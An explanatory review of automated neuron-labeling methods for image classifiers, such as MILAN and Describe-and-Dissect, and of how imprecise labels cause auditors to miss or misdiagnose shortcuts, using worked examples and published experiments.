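1. Find the 15 probe images that activate a neuron most, and highlight the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%.
2. Show the highlighted images to three people, who each summarize in one sentence what the regions contain.
3. Repeat this for many neurons and train a captioning model on the results. The model estimates $p(c \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $c$ for a set of highlighted images $E$.
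4. Train a language model on the sentences alone to estimate $p(c)$, the probability that a person would write $c$ for any neuron at all.
5. For a new neuron, generate 50 candidate descriptions with the captioning model and choose the one with the highest score:

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \log p(c \mid E) - \lambda \log p(c)$$

The second term favors specific descriptions. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 2% and "dog noses" 1.5%, and people write "animals" for 1% of all neurons but "dog noses" for only 0.01%. Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2, which gives "animals" a score of −2.99 and "dog noses" −2.36, so the label is the higher-scoring "dog noses". At full strength, the correction penalized common words like "the" so heavily that the descriptions became ungrammatical.

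The correction can also make a specific but wrong description score higher than a vague but accurate one. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, a phrase 100 times rarer than another needs to be only about 40% as likely, given the images, to get the same score.

### How well do the annotators agree?

The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had to pass a short test by picking the best description for each of two neurons. They wrote 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 neurons from seven networks. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents.

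People often described the same neuron differently. For one neuron, the three annotators wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may be fair descriptions of the same 15 images, but only "long, thin objects" would suggest to an auditor that a garden hose might activate the neuron.

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words in two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. They also trained MILAN on all but one of the networks and compared its labels for the remaining network with the human descriptions:

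| Network left out of training | Annotators with each other | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, trained on Places365 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, trained on ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, trained on Places365 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN's labels matched the annotators' descriptions more closely than those descriptions matched each other. This may simply be because a short, general phrase is close to many different sentences.

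Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, compared labels for 103 ResNet-152 neurons for which at least two of the three annotators had written similar descriptions. On the mpnet measure of similarity to the human descriptions, MILAN's labels scored 0.14 and CLIP-Dissect's scored 0.20, while labeling every neuron "depictions" scored 0.25. They concluded that the annotations are too noisy to serve as the correct answers in a comparison of methods.

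This also weakens the evidence that MILAN works on unfamiliar networks. When Hernandez and colleagues trained it on convolutional networks and tested it on a vision transformer, a different type of network, it scored 0.34, about the same as on the networks in the table. It scored 0.27 when trained on an image generator and tested on classifiers. The seven networks all learned from ImageNet or Places365, so these tests don't cover specialist images such as X-rays. Hernandez and colleagues call the tests a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

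### What MILAN leaves out and adds

MILAN uses a small vocabulary in practice, although it can in principle generate any description. Its 51,585 descriptions of test neurons contain only 1,002 different words, compared with about 4,600 in the human descriptions. They are also shorter, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5. MILAN could easily have no word for a rare shortcut, even if an annotator once described it.

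Hernandez and colleagues give several examples of MILAN's mistakes. One neuron responded to dog faces and cupcakes, but the label left out the cupcakes. MILAN labeled another neuron "noodle dishes", where a person wrote "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". A third neuron responded to crowds, but MILAN described the people next to the highlighted regions and labeled the neuron "athletes".

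The "athletes" label could lead an auditor to miss a model error. A classifier that recognizes basketball by the crowd in the background may fail on a game in an empty gym, but the label mentions only the players.

Omissions also matter when auditors search the labels for particular words. Hernandez and colleagues studied 12 models trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They searched the neuron labels for words such as "face" and "eyes", inspected the matching neurons, and found 142 that responded to unblurred faces. Some seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. Inspecting the matches would catch a neuron wrongly labeled "face", but the search would miss a face neuron labeled "athletes", so the true number is probably higher.

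### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues wanted natural-language labels without having to train a captioning model on descriptions of neurons. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, combines general-purpose models:

1. Crop the regions that activate the neuron most out of its top images, and add the crops to the probe dataset.
2. Take the images and crops that activate the neuron most, and caption each one with BLIP, a captioning model from 2022.
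3. Have a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, shorten each caption and then propose five labels for what the captions have in common.
4. Generate ten pictures of each label with Stable Diffusion and show them to the network. The winning label is the one whose pictures rank highest on a combination of two things: how strongly they activate the neuron, and how similar CLIP finds them to the original images.

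Cropping should prevent mistakes like "athletes", because a crop of the crowd contains nothing else for the captioning model to describe. *SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) uses masks for the same purpose, highlighting the regions that matter for the neuron's activation so that the rest of the image doesn't mislead the labeler. Neither technique is very precise in a network's late layers. ResNet-50's last activation maps usually have only 7 × 7 positions, so a region around a small watermark will include part of what is next to it.

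Captioning models describe whatever is prominent in a picture, whether or not the neuron responds to it. Bai and colleagues report that BLIP's captions often contain irrelevant details and sometimes repeat nonsensical phrases. BLIP-2, its successor, missed some simple visual features in early layers that BLIP had described. Bai and colleagues expect Describe-and-Dissect to miss purely visual properties such as contrast and position, because it turns images into text before it looks for a pattern.

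These are selected examples, and Bai and colleagues didn't count how often captions omit or invent something. They also didn't test watermarks or hospital markings. A captioning model would probably overlook a faint mark in the corner of a photograph, but that is an inference from the other omissions.

The language model can remove a shortcut even when the captions mention it. It first simplifies each caption separately, with instructions to delete "any unnecessary details". Suppose ten captions describe ten different animals, each "with small white text in the corner". The text is the only thing the images share, but in any single caption it looks like an unnecessary detail. If the language model deletes it from each one, the later search for similarities can't find it.

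The second prompt specifies a label of one to five words that covers "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities. This makes the label less sensitive to a few bad captions, but it can also hide a second trigger. If eight images show dogs and two show cupcakes, the label "dogs" satisfies the prompt but describes the neuron incompletely. Bai and colleagues found that Describe-and-Dissect tends to give polysemantic neurons a generic label such as "patterned items". They also describe a version that returns several labels when the best candidates differ enough in meaning, but it can only return labels the language model proposed.

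Generating pictures of each candidate label and testing whether they activate the neuron should eliminate some inventions, since pictures of an unrelated feature shouldn't activate it, but others remain. For a neuron that probably responded to animal ears, the final label left out the ears and wrongly included "resting". Pictures of resting animals presumably show ears too, so they would still activate the neuron. When people rated labels for 200 neurons on a scale of 1 to 5, choosing among the candidates this way raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97.

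Bai and colleagues labeled neurons in a ResNet-50 trained to recognize types of land in satellite photographs. Their probe dataset mixed satellite images with everyday photographs, and 42% of the neurons in one layer got the label "fishing". Removing all of these neurons didn't change the accuracy for any of the ten classes. One possible explanation is that they hardly respond to satellite images, so their top images were everyday photographs and the captions described those. If so, we can learn little from the label about how the model classifies land.

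People still preferred Describe-and-Dissect's labels, rating them 4.15 out of 5 on average for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect's and 3.21 for MILAN's. But the raters compared each label with the neuron's top ten images, so the ratings don't measure whether the label fits the neuron's behavior on other images.

Bai and colleagues also tested the labels on more than the top images. For each class in three image collections, they found the neuron whose label was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation separated that class from the rest. The average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74 with Describe-and-Dissect's labels and between 0.59 and 0.65 with MILAN's. Describe-and-Dissect's labels are therefore more useful for finding a neuron that detects a given class, though they are far from reliable.

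### Why top-activating images mislead

MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect both discard most of the information in a neuron's activations. If the probe dataset has 50,000 images, the 15 that MILAN uses are the 0.03% that activate the neuron most. A feature that activates the neuron slightly less than another may not appear in any of them.

Suppose we run 10,000 probe X-rays through a pneumonia model and record one neuron's activations. 500 of the images show lung opacity, with activations spread evenly between 6 and 10. Another 500 have a hospital marking but no opacity, with activations spread evenly between 4 and 8. The remaining 9,000 stay below 2. The 250 images with the highest activations all show lung opacity, because no image with only a marking goes above 8. A label based on the top 15 images, or even the top 100, will be some version of "lung opacity".

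Yet the marking also activates the neuron strongly. The neuron's average activation is 6 on X-rays with the marking and 8 on those with opacity. If its influence on the prediction is proportional to its activation, the marking pushes the model towards pneumonia three quarters as strongly as opacity does. Even accurate captions of every top image would miss this error.

The label can also be too narrow. If the neuron's activation rises with the size of the cloudy area, the top 15 X-rays may all show lungs that are almost entirely white. A captioning model might then write "white lungs", and an auditor would wrongly assume that the neuron does not respond to mild cases.

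In *NeuroInspect*, Ju, Park and Lee (2023) describe a possible real example, neuron 3 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18. They could recognize some of the neuron's concepts in the ImageNet validation images that activated it most, but they found no sign of spiders there, although spiders also seemed to activate it. The evidence for spiders came from artificial images they had optimized to activate both the neuron and a chosen class. This optimization could produce features that ordinary photographs of spiders don't have, so it would be useful to check whether real photographs of spiders activate the neuron.

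Using more top images, an obvious remedy, can lower label scores. When Bouanani and colleagues increased the number from 30 to 100 for a ResNet-50, scores on DMA, a metric based on generated images, fell from 28.2% to 24.2% for SemanticLens and from 31.1% to 29.6% for CLIP-Dissect. DMA gives higher scores to labels that describe a neuron's strongest trigger, so a label that also covers a weaker trigger could score lower and still be a better description.

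Examining different levels of activation separately, as La Rosa and Gilpin do, may work better. In the X-ray example, the images with activations between 4 and 6 all have the hospital marking and none show opacity. A captioning model given only those images would be much more likely to find the shortcut.

### Do better captioning models help?

Better captioning models have scored only modestly higher in tests that use human descriptions. *DeViL* (2023) compares three captioning systems trained on MILAN's annotations. The average BERTScore was 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for ClipCap and 0.382 for DeViL, the paper's own method. However, because the annotations are so noisy, a much better description might not score much higher.

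Bai and colleagues also replaced BLIP, the captioning model in Describe-and-Dissect, with BLIP-2. The new labels had an average CLIP similarity of 0.87 to the old ones, which they take as a sign that the choice of captioning model matters little. But CLIP gives high similarities even to loosely related texts. In their test of MILAN's annotations, for example, "depictions" reached 0.79. When they replaced both BLIP and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, which can read images directly, many labels were similar and some were worse.

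Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo improved the labels in one small test, but the test is poor evidence that a better language model would improve labels in general. On 26 output neurons, the labels' mpnet similarity to the class names rose from 0.14 to 0.45. GPT-3.5 had scored 0.46 on all 1,000 output neurons, so either these 26 were unusually difficult for it or something went wrong in that run.

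### Do contrasting images help?

FALCON, a 2023 method by Kalibhat and colleagues, used contrastive examples before CSP did. As Bouanani and colleagues describe it, FALCON finds words for a neuron's top images and for similar images that barely activate it, and deletes any word that comes up for both. This can remove "lung" from the label of a neuron that responds to hospital markings. FALCON can also delete "marking" if that word comes up for the low-activation images, even if the word fits the top images much better. Only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, so the method focuses on groups of neurons.

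Bouanani and colleagues avoid this step by giving both groups of images to a vision-language model. They tested InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 models with 8 to 38 billion parameters. The contrasting images significantly raised the labels' SCS, the score based on SigLIP, for all but one model. The largest improvement, over 18%, was for InternVL3-38B.

In one of their examples, a neuron's top images showed women in various settings. Without contrasting images, the labeling model proposed broad labels related to human activity. When it also saw contrasting images, which mostly showed men, its labels consistently mentioned women. An auditor checking for bias who read only the first labels would have missed that the neuron distinguishes between men and women.

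On average, though, contrast adds less than captioning itself. Contrastive candidate labels raised DMA by about 10%, but candidates written without contrast raised it by 8.0%, so much of the benefit came from having more descriptive labels to choose from.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) extends the idea by giving the labeling model two altered versions of each image, one that lowers the feature's activation and one that raises it. If small white letters appear as the activation rises, they are a better candidate for the label than something that just tends to be in the same photographs.

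Low-activation images mainly help rule out features that accompany the real trigger. They can't recover a trigger that is missing from the top images. In the X-ray example, similar X-rays with low activations could show that the neuron doesn't respond to ribs, but the hospital marking would still be absent from the top images. Bouanani and colleagues also prompt the model for concepts present in all nine top images, so a marking that appeared in only four of them wouldn't qualify as a label.

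## How does a wrong label lead to a false or missed error diagnosis?

When two features nearly always appear together in the probe images, a few honest mistakes by the labeler can decide which of them a neuron is named after. Waterbirds and water show how this happens. Suppose an auditor probes a bird classifier with 1,000 images:

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 475 | 25 |
| No waterbird | 25 | 475 |

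One neuron is active on exactly the 500 images with a waterbird, wherever the bird is. The labeler always recognizes water but recognizes only 85% of the waterbirds, perhaps because some are small or half hidden. It never reports a bird that isn't there.

The verdicts for "waterbird" cover 425 of the 500 active images and no others, so the IoU is 425/500, or 0.85. The verdicts for "water" cover 475 of the active images and 25 inactive ones, so the IoU is 475/525, or 0.90. The neuron therefore gets the label "water", and the auditor concludes that the model recognizes waterbirds by their background. A developer who acts on this false diagnosis by deleting the neuron will remove a working bird detector.

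Suppose instead that the neuron is active on the 500 images with water, and the labeler recognizes every waterbird but detects water in only 85% of those images. "Waterbird" now scores 0.90 and "water" 0.85, so the neuron is labeled "waterbird." The model relies on water as a shortcut, but an auditor reading the label has no reason to look for it.

Both labels come out right if the probe dataset has 250 images in each of the four groups:

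| Images | Neuron responds to | IoU for "waterbird" | IoU for "water" | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly together | waterbirds | 0.85 | **0.90** | spurious |
| Mostly together | water | **0.90** | 0.85 | missed |
| Balanced | waterbirds | **0.85** | 0.33 | correct |
| Balanced | water | 0.33 | **0.85** | correct |

The labeler is just as unreliable on the balanced set, but the wrong concept now matches only 250 of the 750 images where the neuron is active or that concept is present, so its score falls sharply.

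Switching to AUC would still favor the wrong label on the original images. For the neuron that detects waterbirds, "water" has an AUC of 0.95 and "waterbird" 0.93 (counting ties as half). Resampling the images wouldn't reveal the mistake, because "water" would score higher in almost every run.

### How many exceptions are enough?

The images don't have to be perfectly balanced. Let $e$ be the share of waterbird images without water, and suppose the same share of water images has no waterbird. Let $d$ be the share of the neuron's true concept that the labeler recognizes. The true concept then has an IoU of $d$, and the other has an IoU of $(1-e)/(1+e)$. The right label wins when

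$$e > \frac{1-d}{1+d}$$

When $d$ is 0.85, the exceptions must make up just over 8%. In the example, 41 images of each exception would be enough, instead of 25. If the labeler recognizes only half of the waterbirds, the exceptions must make up more than a third.

Adding more images of the same kind doesn't help, because $e$ stays at 5%. Someone has to look for waterbirds on land and for water without waterbirds, and nobody will do that unless they already suspect the background. The label "water" raises that suspicion in the spurious case, but the label "waterbird" in the missed case gives the auditor no more reason to vary the water than to vary the sky, the reeds or a watermark. Varying everything isn't practical, since ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations.

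Balancing the image set also helps less if the labeler's mistakes depend on the background. In the extreme case, a labeler that reports a waterbird whenever it detects water gives the same verdicts for "water" and "waterbird", so the two words would tie at 0.33 even in the balanced set. CLIP scored absent body parts as highly as visible ones on some bird photographs, which suggests that a milder version of this problem is realistic.

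### When the label is right but the neuron has little influence

A correct label describes what activates a neuron. The neuron's effect on the prediction also depends on what the network does with the activation. In the last hidden layer of most classifiers, this is easy to calculate. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on image $x$, the score for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

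where $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects the neuron to the class and $b_k$ is a constant. A neuron with an activation of 8 on every picture of water and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.08 to the "waterbird" score. Another neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 3. Labeling methods look only at the activations, so they can't distinguish a harmless water detector from a dangerous one.

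Earlier layers have no such simple product, but researchers can remove a neuron and see what changes. Hernandez and colleagues did this with MILAN's labels in 2022. They took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of the images. Every test image had a random, usually wrong, class name in the corner. A ResNet18 trained on these images classified 58.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 69.9% on test data without the misleading text.

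MILAN described 1,024 of the network's neurons, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers then tested which of these neurons were responsible for the errors:

1. Remove each of the 300 neurons on its own and measure how much accuracy falls on validation images.
2. Rank the neurons from the smallest loss to the largest.
3. Remove them one after another in this order, and measure accuracy on the images with misleading text.

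Removing 13 neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When the researchers ranked all the neurons in the same way but ignored their labels, accuracy rose by less than 1 point. The labels therefore helped the researchers find neurons through which the text caused errors.

The improvement closed less than half of the 11-point gap, though, and the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop removing neurons. An auditor who doesn't yet know about the shortcut wouldn't have those images. If the researchers had used only validation images to decide when to stop, they would have removed eight neurons and gained 3.1 points.

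The ranking may also have kept the most harmful neurons from being removed. The validation images came from the same mixture as the training images, so about half of them showed the correct class name. A neuron that detects the name helps the network on these images. Removing it therefore appears to hurt performance, which puts it near the end of the ranking. The experiment doesn't show how many of the other 287 text neurons were harmless and how many were both useful and harmful.

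As with face neurons, the search could have missed some text neurons because MILAN described them in different words. The researchers knew what to search for because they had added the text themselves.

In a second experiment, Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the wording of a label predicts a neuron's influence. They removed neurons from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, 2% at a time, ordered by features of their labels. Removing neurons whose labels had many adjectives or prepositions reduced accuracy faster than removing random neurons. Removing neurons whose labels combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", reduced it more slowly.

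An auditor still has reason to check neurons with mixed labels. The difference might come from the layer instead of the label, because neurons described with adjectives were most common in early layers, those described with prepositions in middle layers, and those described with very different words in late layers. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a shortcut's importance, because a neuron that causes every error in one of 1,000 classes can change it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

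### Who decides that a feature is a shortcut?

An auditor with a correct label still has to judge whether the feature belongs to the class. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, had people make this judgment directly from images, without putting a name to each feature first. They worked as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Neurons in such networks often respond to things that people can recognize.
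2. For each class, average every last-layer neuron's contribution (its activation times its weight) over the training images that the network assigns to the class. Keep the top five neurons.
3. Show five crowd workers the five images of the class that most activate the neuron. Add heatmaps of the active regions and altered images that exaggerate whatever activates the neuron.
4. Ask whether the neuron focuses on the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers choose the main object, the feature is "core", and otherwise it is "spurious", meaning a shortcut.

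The workers judged 160 of 1,160 features in 232 classes to be shortcuts. At least one shortcut turned up in 93 classes.

All the images for a neuron come from one class, so the object and its usual background appear together even more consistently than in the waterbird example. The heatmaps can separate the object from its background when the two occupy different parts of the picture. They are less useful for a feature that overlaps with the object, and Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race.

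Their results include a real case similar to the waterbird example. Workers judged the water around drakes (male ducks) to be a shortcut. To test this, the researchers added random noise to one highlighted region at a time and gave the images to an ordinary ResNet-50, which had recognized 95.4% of the drakes without noise. Accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise was in any of the shortcut regions, but by at most 4.6 points when it was in a core region, such as the bird's head.

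This is good evidence that the network depends on the regions around the bird. It doesn't prove that the network needs water, because the noise removes the water but also adds a texture that may look like something else. The researchers repeated the test with a similar total amount of noise in each region and found similar trends.

Drakes are one of the clearer cases. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise in some shortcut region lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points more than noise in some core region. Across all the classes in the study, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in shortcut regions as from noise in core regions.

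These numbers make the workers' judgments look more certain than they are. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", the workers judged all five features to be shortcuts. But a space bar is nearly always part of a keyboard. If the network used the other keys to recognize it, calling that an error would be technically correct but not very useful.

Workers could also give similar neurons opposite labels. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the results and found four neurons for the class "groom" with nearly the same top images and heatmaps. The workers had judged three to be shortcuts and one to be core. Three of the four decisions were 3 to 2, so one worker's vote could have reversed any of those three.

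*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the procedure to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and reports 630 shortcut features in 357 classes. It also checks whether the feature that people saw in five images is still the one the heatmaps highlight in a larger set. The feature failed this check in 3.5% of the core cases and 13.2% of the shortcut cases. Shortcut labels were therefore nearly four times as likely to fail as core labels, and someone who relied on the five images alone would have listed 83 doubtful shortcuts.

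### Shortcuts that the top neurons did not reveal

Neuhaus and colleagues also documented missed diagnoses. For closer study, they selected 100 of the ImageNet classes in which they had found shortcuts. The extended version of Salient ImageNet listed no shortcut for 46 of them. The missed shortcuts included bird feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car", and eucalyptus and other plants for "koala". The network that Singla and Feizi had studied relied on all three.

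Choosing the top five neurons by their average contribution may explain why the feeder was missed. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one appears in another 15%. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the hummingbird score when a feeder is fully visible and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is 0.3. A neuron that adds 0.5 on every image ranks higher, even though it adds only a quarter as much when a feeder is fully visible. Ranking by average therefore favors features that are common in the class over features that cause errors on a few images.

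The top five also contained duplicates. For "badger", three of the five neurons had exactly the same five top images, so the workers saw at most three different sets of images.

Neuhaus and colleagues looked at weighted combinations of neurons instead:

1. For every training image of a class, multiply each last-layer activation by its weight for that class.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the combinations of neurons along which these products vary most. Because the combinations are perpendicular to one another, they are less likely to duplicate each other.
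3. For each of the top 128 combinations, start from a plain gray image and change it to increase the combination's contribution to the class score.
4. Keep the ten combinations whose generated images the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence.
5. Show these images to a researcher, together with the five training images that rank highest for each combination and their heatmaps. The researcher marks a combination as a shortcut if they consistently show something other than the class object.

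A second person checked the results, leaving 322 shortcuts in 233 classes. The first person needed only about 45 seconds per class.

The generated image is a useful addition because it doesn't start from a picture of the object. If a gray image turns into a bird feeder and the network is confident that it is a hummingbird, the feeder is a likely cause. The researchers then confirmed the shortcuts with real photographs. For each of the 100 selected classes, they collected 75 that showed the shortcut without the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird.

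A network that didn't rely on the shortcuts would give the class a higher score on every real photograph of the object than on any of these pictures, for an AUC of 1. The average AUC over the 100 classes was 0.63 for the network used to find the shortcuts. For other networks trained only on ImageNet, it was mostly between 0.75 and 0.88, and it reached 0.92 for some that were also trained on larger datasets. Shortcuts found in one network affected many others, which suggests that they came largely from the training images.

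These figures overstate how often the shortcuts cause errors, because the researchers included a photograph only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it. In a smaller test without this filter, they collected ten photographs for each of three classes. The first network mistook six of the feeders for hummingbirds, eight of the pictures of buildings and canals for gondolas, and seven of the US flags for flagpoles. Thirty photographs is a very small sample, but the shortcuts clearly caused errors even without the filter.

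A high AUC can also hide errors. For "quill", the network ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 but still classified more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting as quills. The AUC was high because the network classified these pictures with less confidence than real quills.

Neuhaus and colleagues then removed the positive contribution of each shortcut combination from the class score. On the same thirty photographs, the errors fell from six to three for hummingbirds, from eight to four for gondolas and from seven to none for flagpoles. Over the 100 classes, the network's average AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 0.6 percentage points. These combinations therefore caused some of the errors. But half of the hummingbird and gondola errors remained, so something else in the network must also have responded to the feeders and the canals.

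The method can miss shortcuts too. It shows people ten combinations per class, and the shortcut has to dominate a generated image on its own. In the ox example, a palm tree, a cart and a person had much more effect together than separately, and a shortcut like that could easily fail this test. The comparison with Salient ImageNet starts from shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues found, so it can't show how many of Salient ImageNet's 630 features they missed.

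Both papers used networks from 2023 or earlier, and newer classifiers may have different shortcuts. But the methods are still in use. In 2025, Dreyer and colleagues adopted the test with shortcut-only pictures to study the "ox" class, and in 2026, LINE followed the Salient ImageNet procedure to search for bias features.

### When a neuron has several triggers

The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons for 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the classes have to share many of them. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that Salient ImageNet lists some neurons as core for one class and as a shortcut for another, even though the images for the two classes look quite different. A diagnosis that calls a neuron a shortcut is therefore incomplete unless it names the class.

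A label that names only one of a neuron's triggers can hide a shortcut, as with the X-ray neuron that responded to both lung opacity and a hospital marking. It can also lead a developer to delete too much. If a neuron responds to both ducks and fishing boats but is labeled "fishing boat", a developer who deletes it as a shortcut for the class "drake" would also remove a duck detector.

Even a label that mentions both of a neuron's triggers can lead to a mistake. Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron that MILAN described as responding to both animals and vehicles. Based on its weights, the neuron strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle from one photograph into another, the network predicted "amphibian". They presented this as a vehicle triggering an unrelated animal class.

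But the ImageNet class "amphibian" refers to amphibious vehicles, not to frogs and newts. The network had probably confused one military vehicle with another, a much more ordinary mistake. MILAN's label may well have been right, and the intervention did change the prediction, but the ambiguous class name led to a spurious diagnosis.

### Removing labeled neurons from a skin-cancer model

Dreyer and colleagues used neuron labels from SemanticLens to debug a medical model, a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. The labels came from WhyLesionCLIP, the CLIP model for skin lesions discussed earlier. The researchers supplied two lists of concepts, one of signs that dermatologists look for, such as an irregular border or a blue-white veil, and one of known artifacts, including rulers, hairs, band-aids and reddish skin.

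SemanticLens found neurons for several of the artifacts. Relevance scores indicated that the model used red skin and blue band-aids as strong evidence against melanoma, and rulers as slightly stronger evidence for it. Using redness could be legitimate in principle, since it is a property of the skin, but the researchers decided that background redness shouldn't influence the diagnosis.

They tried two remedies. First, they used the labels to choose 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer and deleted them. Second, they retrained the model on altered data. They removed training images that contained the artifacts, which they had found by looking at the images that activated the labeled neurons, and pasted artifacts onto random training images so that a band-aid or ruler no longer predicted the diagnosis.

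Both remedies improved accuracy on test images without artifacts. For melanoma, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. A developer who checked only these results might have concluded that deleting the neurons had solved the problem.

The researchers then added artifacts to the clean test images and found that deleting the neurons had barely reduced the model's sensitivity to the artifacts. A red tint still lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made the model much less sensitive.

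Deletion may have failed for several reasons. The labels may have missed other neurons that respond to the artifacts. The 472 remaining neurons may each carry a little of the same information, too little for "red skin" to be the best label for any of them. Or the artificial tint may affect the model differently than naturally red skin does.

The direction of the error somewhat supports the last explanation. If the model treats redness as evidence against melanoma, adding red should make it more accurate on the other lesions, not less. The tint might hide details the model uses, or activate neurons that push it towards a melanoma diagnosis. Either way, the relevance scores for "red skin" didn't predict the effect of making the images redder.

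The labels still helped the researchers choose what to vary during retraining. Retraining requires someone to notice that rulers are a problem, but not to identify every neuron that responds to them. An artifact that appeared neither in the labels nor on the researchers' list would have stayed in the training images.

A list of possible causes can also lead to false diagnoses. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained a network on red fives and green eights, then transferred parts of it into CLIP. They used four captions about color and shape to test which of the two the network relied on. The method correctly identified color. After they retrained the network on gray digits, shape became the dominant explanation, but the method still attributed some of the results to color. They explain this partly by the captions, which still included red and green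 as possible answers although the digits were now gray.

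## How well do these tools find a defect that is known to be there?

When an audit of an ordinary model finds no shortcut, the auditor can't tell whether the tool missed one or the model has none. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by planting a defect. They train a model to rely on a shortcut, then check whether the tool reports it. If they also run the tool on a model they have confirmed to be sound, they can count false alarms as well as misses.

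Hernandez and colleagues planted a defect by writing class names on training images, but they knew which words to search for in the neuron labels.

### Shortcuts the user does and doesn't suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured how much it matters to know about the defect in advance. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

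They then confirmed that each model had the intended defect. They added the signal to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured the share it now assigned to the class with the signal. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if this share was above 85%, and as sound if it stayed below 10% for every class and all three signals.

They tested three kinds of explanation, none of which labels neurons:

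- Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most for the prediction.
- TCAV, which uses concept vectors to measure how strongly a class depends on concepts that the user supplies.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

All three methods could reveal the tag when the user already suspected it and tested for it. TCAV also detected the stripes, but it detected the blur poorly. When the user didn't supply the tag as a concept, TCAV's scores for the other concepts did not differ significantly between the sound model and the one that relied on the tag.

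Heatmaps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On the dog photographs, four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for the model that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for the sound model, which ignored it. A heatmap that highlights a hospital tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the tag. TCAV, by contrast, correctly indicated that the sound models didn't rely on the signals.

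Evidence about unsuspected shortcuts is harder to interpret. On images without the tag, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the two models (0.32 to 0.42). But heatmaps from two networks can differ for many reasons, and auditors rarely have a sound copy of the model to compare against. A follow-up, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all.

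Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half of the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
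|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered its median rating by one point, which suggests that people had some doubt about the model but did not identify its defect. The warning also led people who saw TCAV's results to rate the sound model one point lower.

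Neuron labels could in principle do better on unsuspected shortcuts, because a method with an open vocabulary can name a hospital tag that nobody asked about. Adebayo and colleagues' design would be a good way to test this, but they didn't apply it to neuron labels.

### Hidden triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50. One trigger made the network classify pictures containing a fork as a cicada. Others were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, or an overall style, such as the texture of jellybeans. The tools generated images designed to make the network predict the target class, in the hope that these images would show the trigger. For each trigger, 100 people per tool looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

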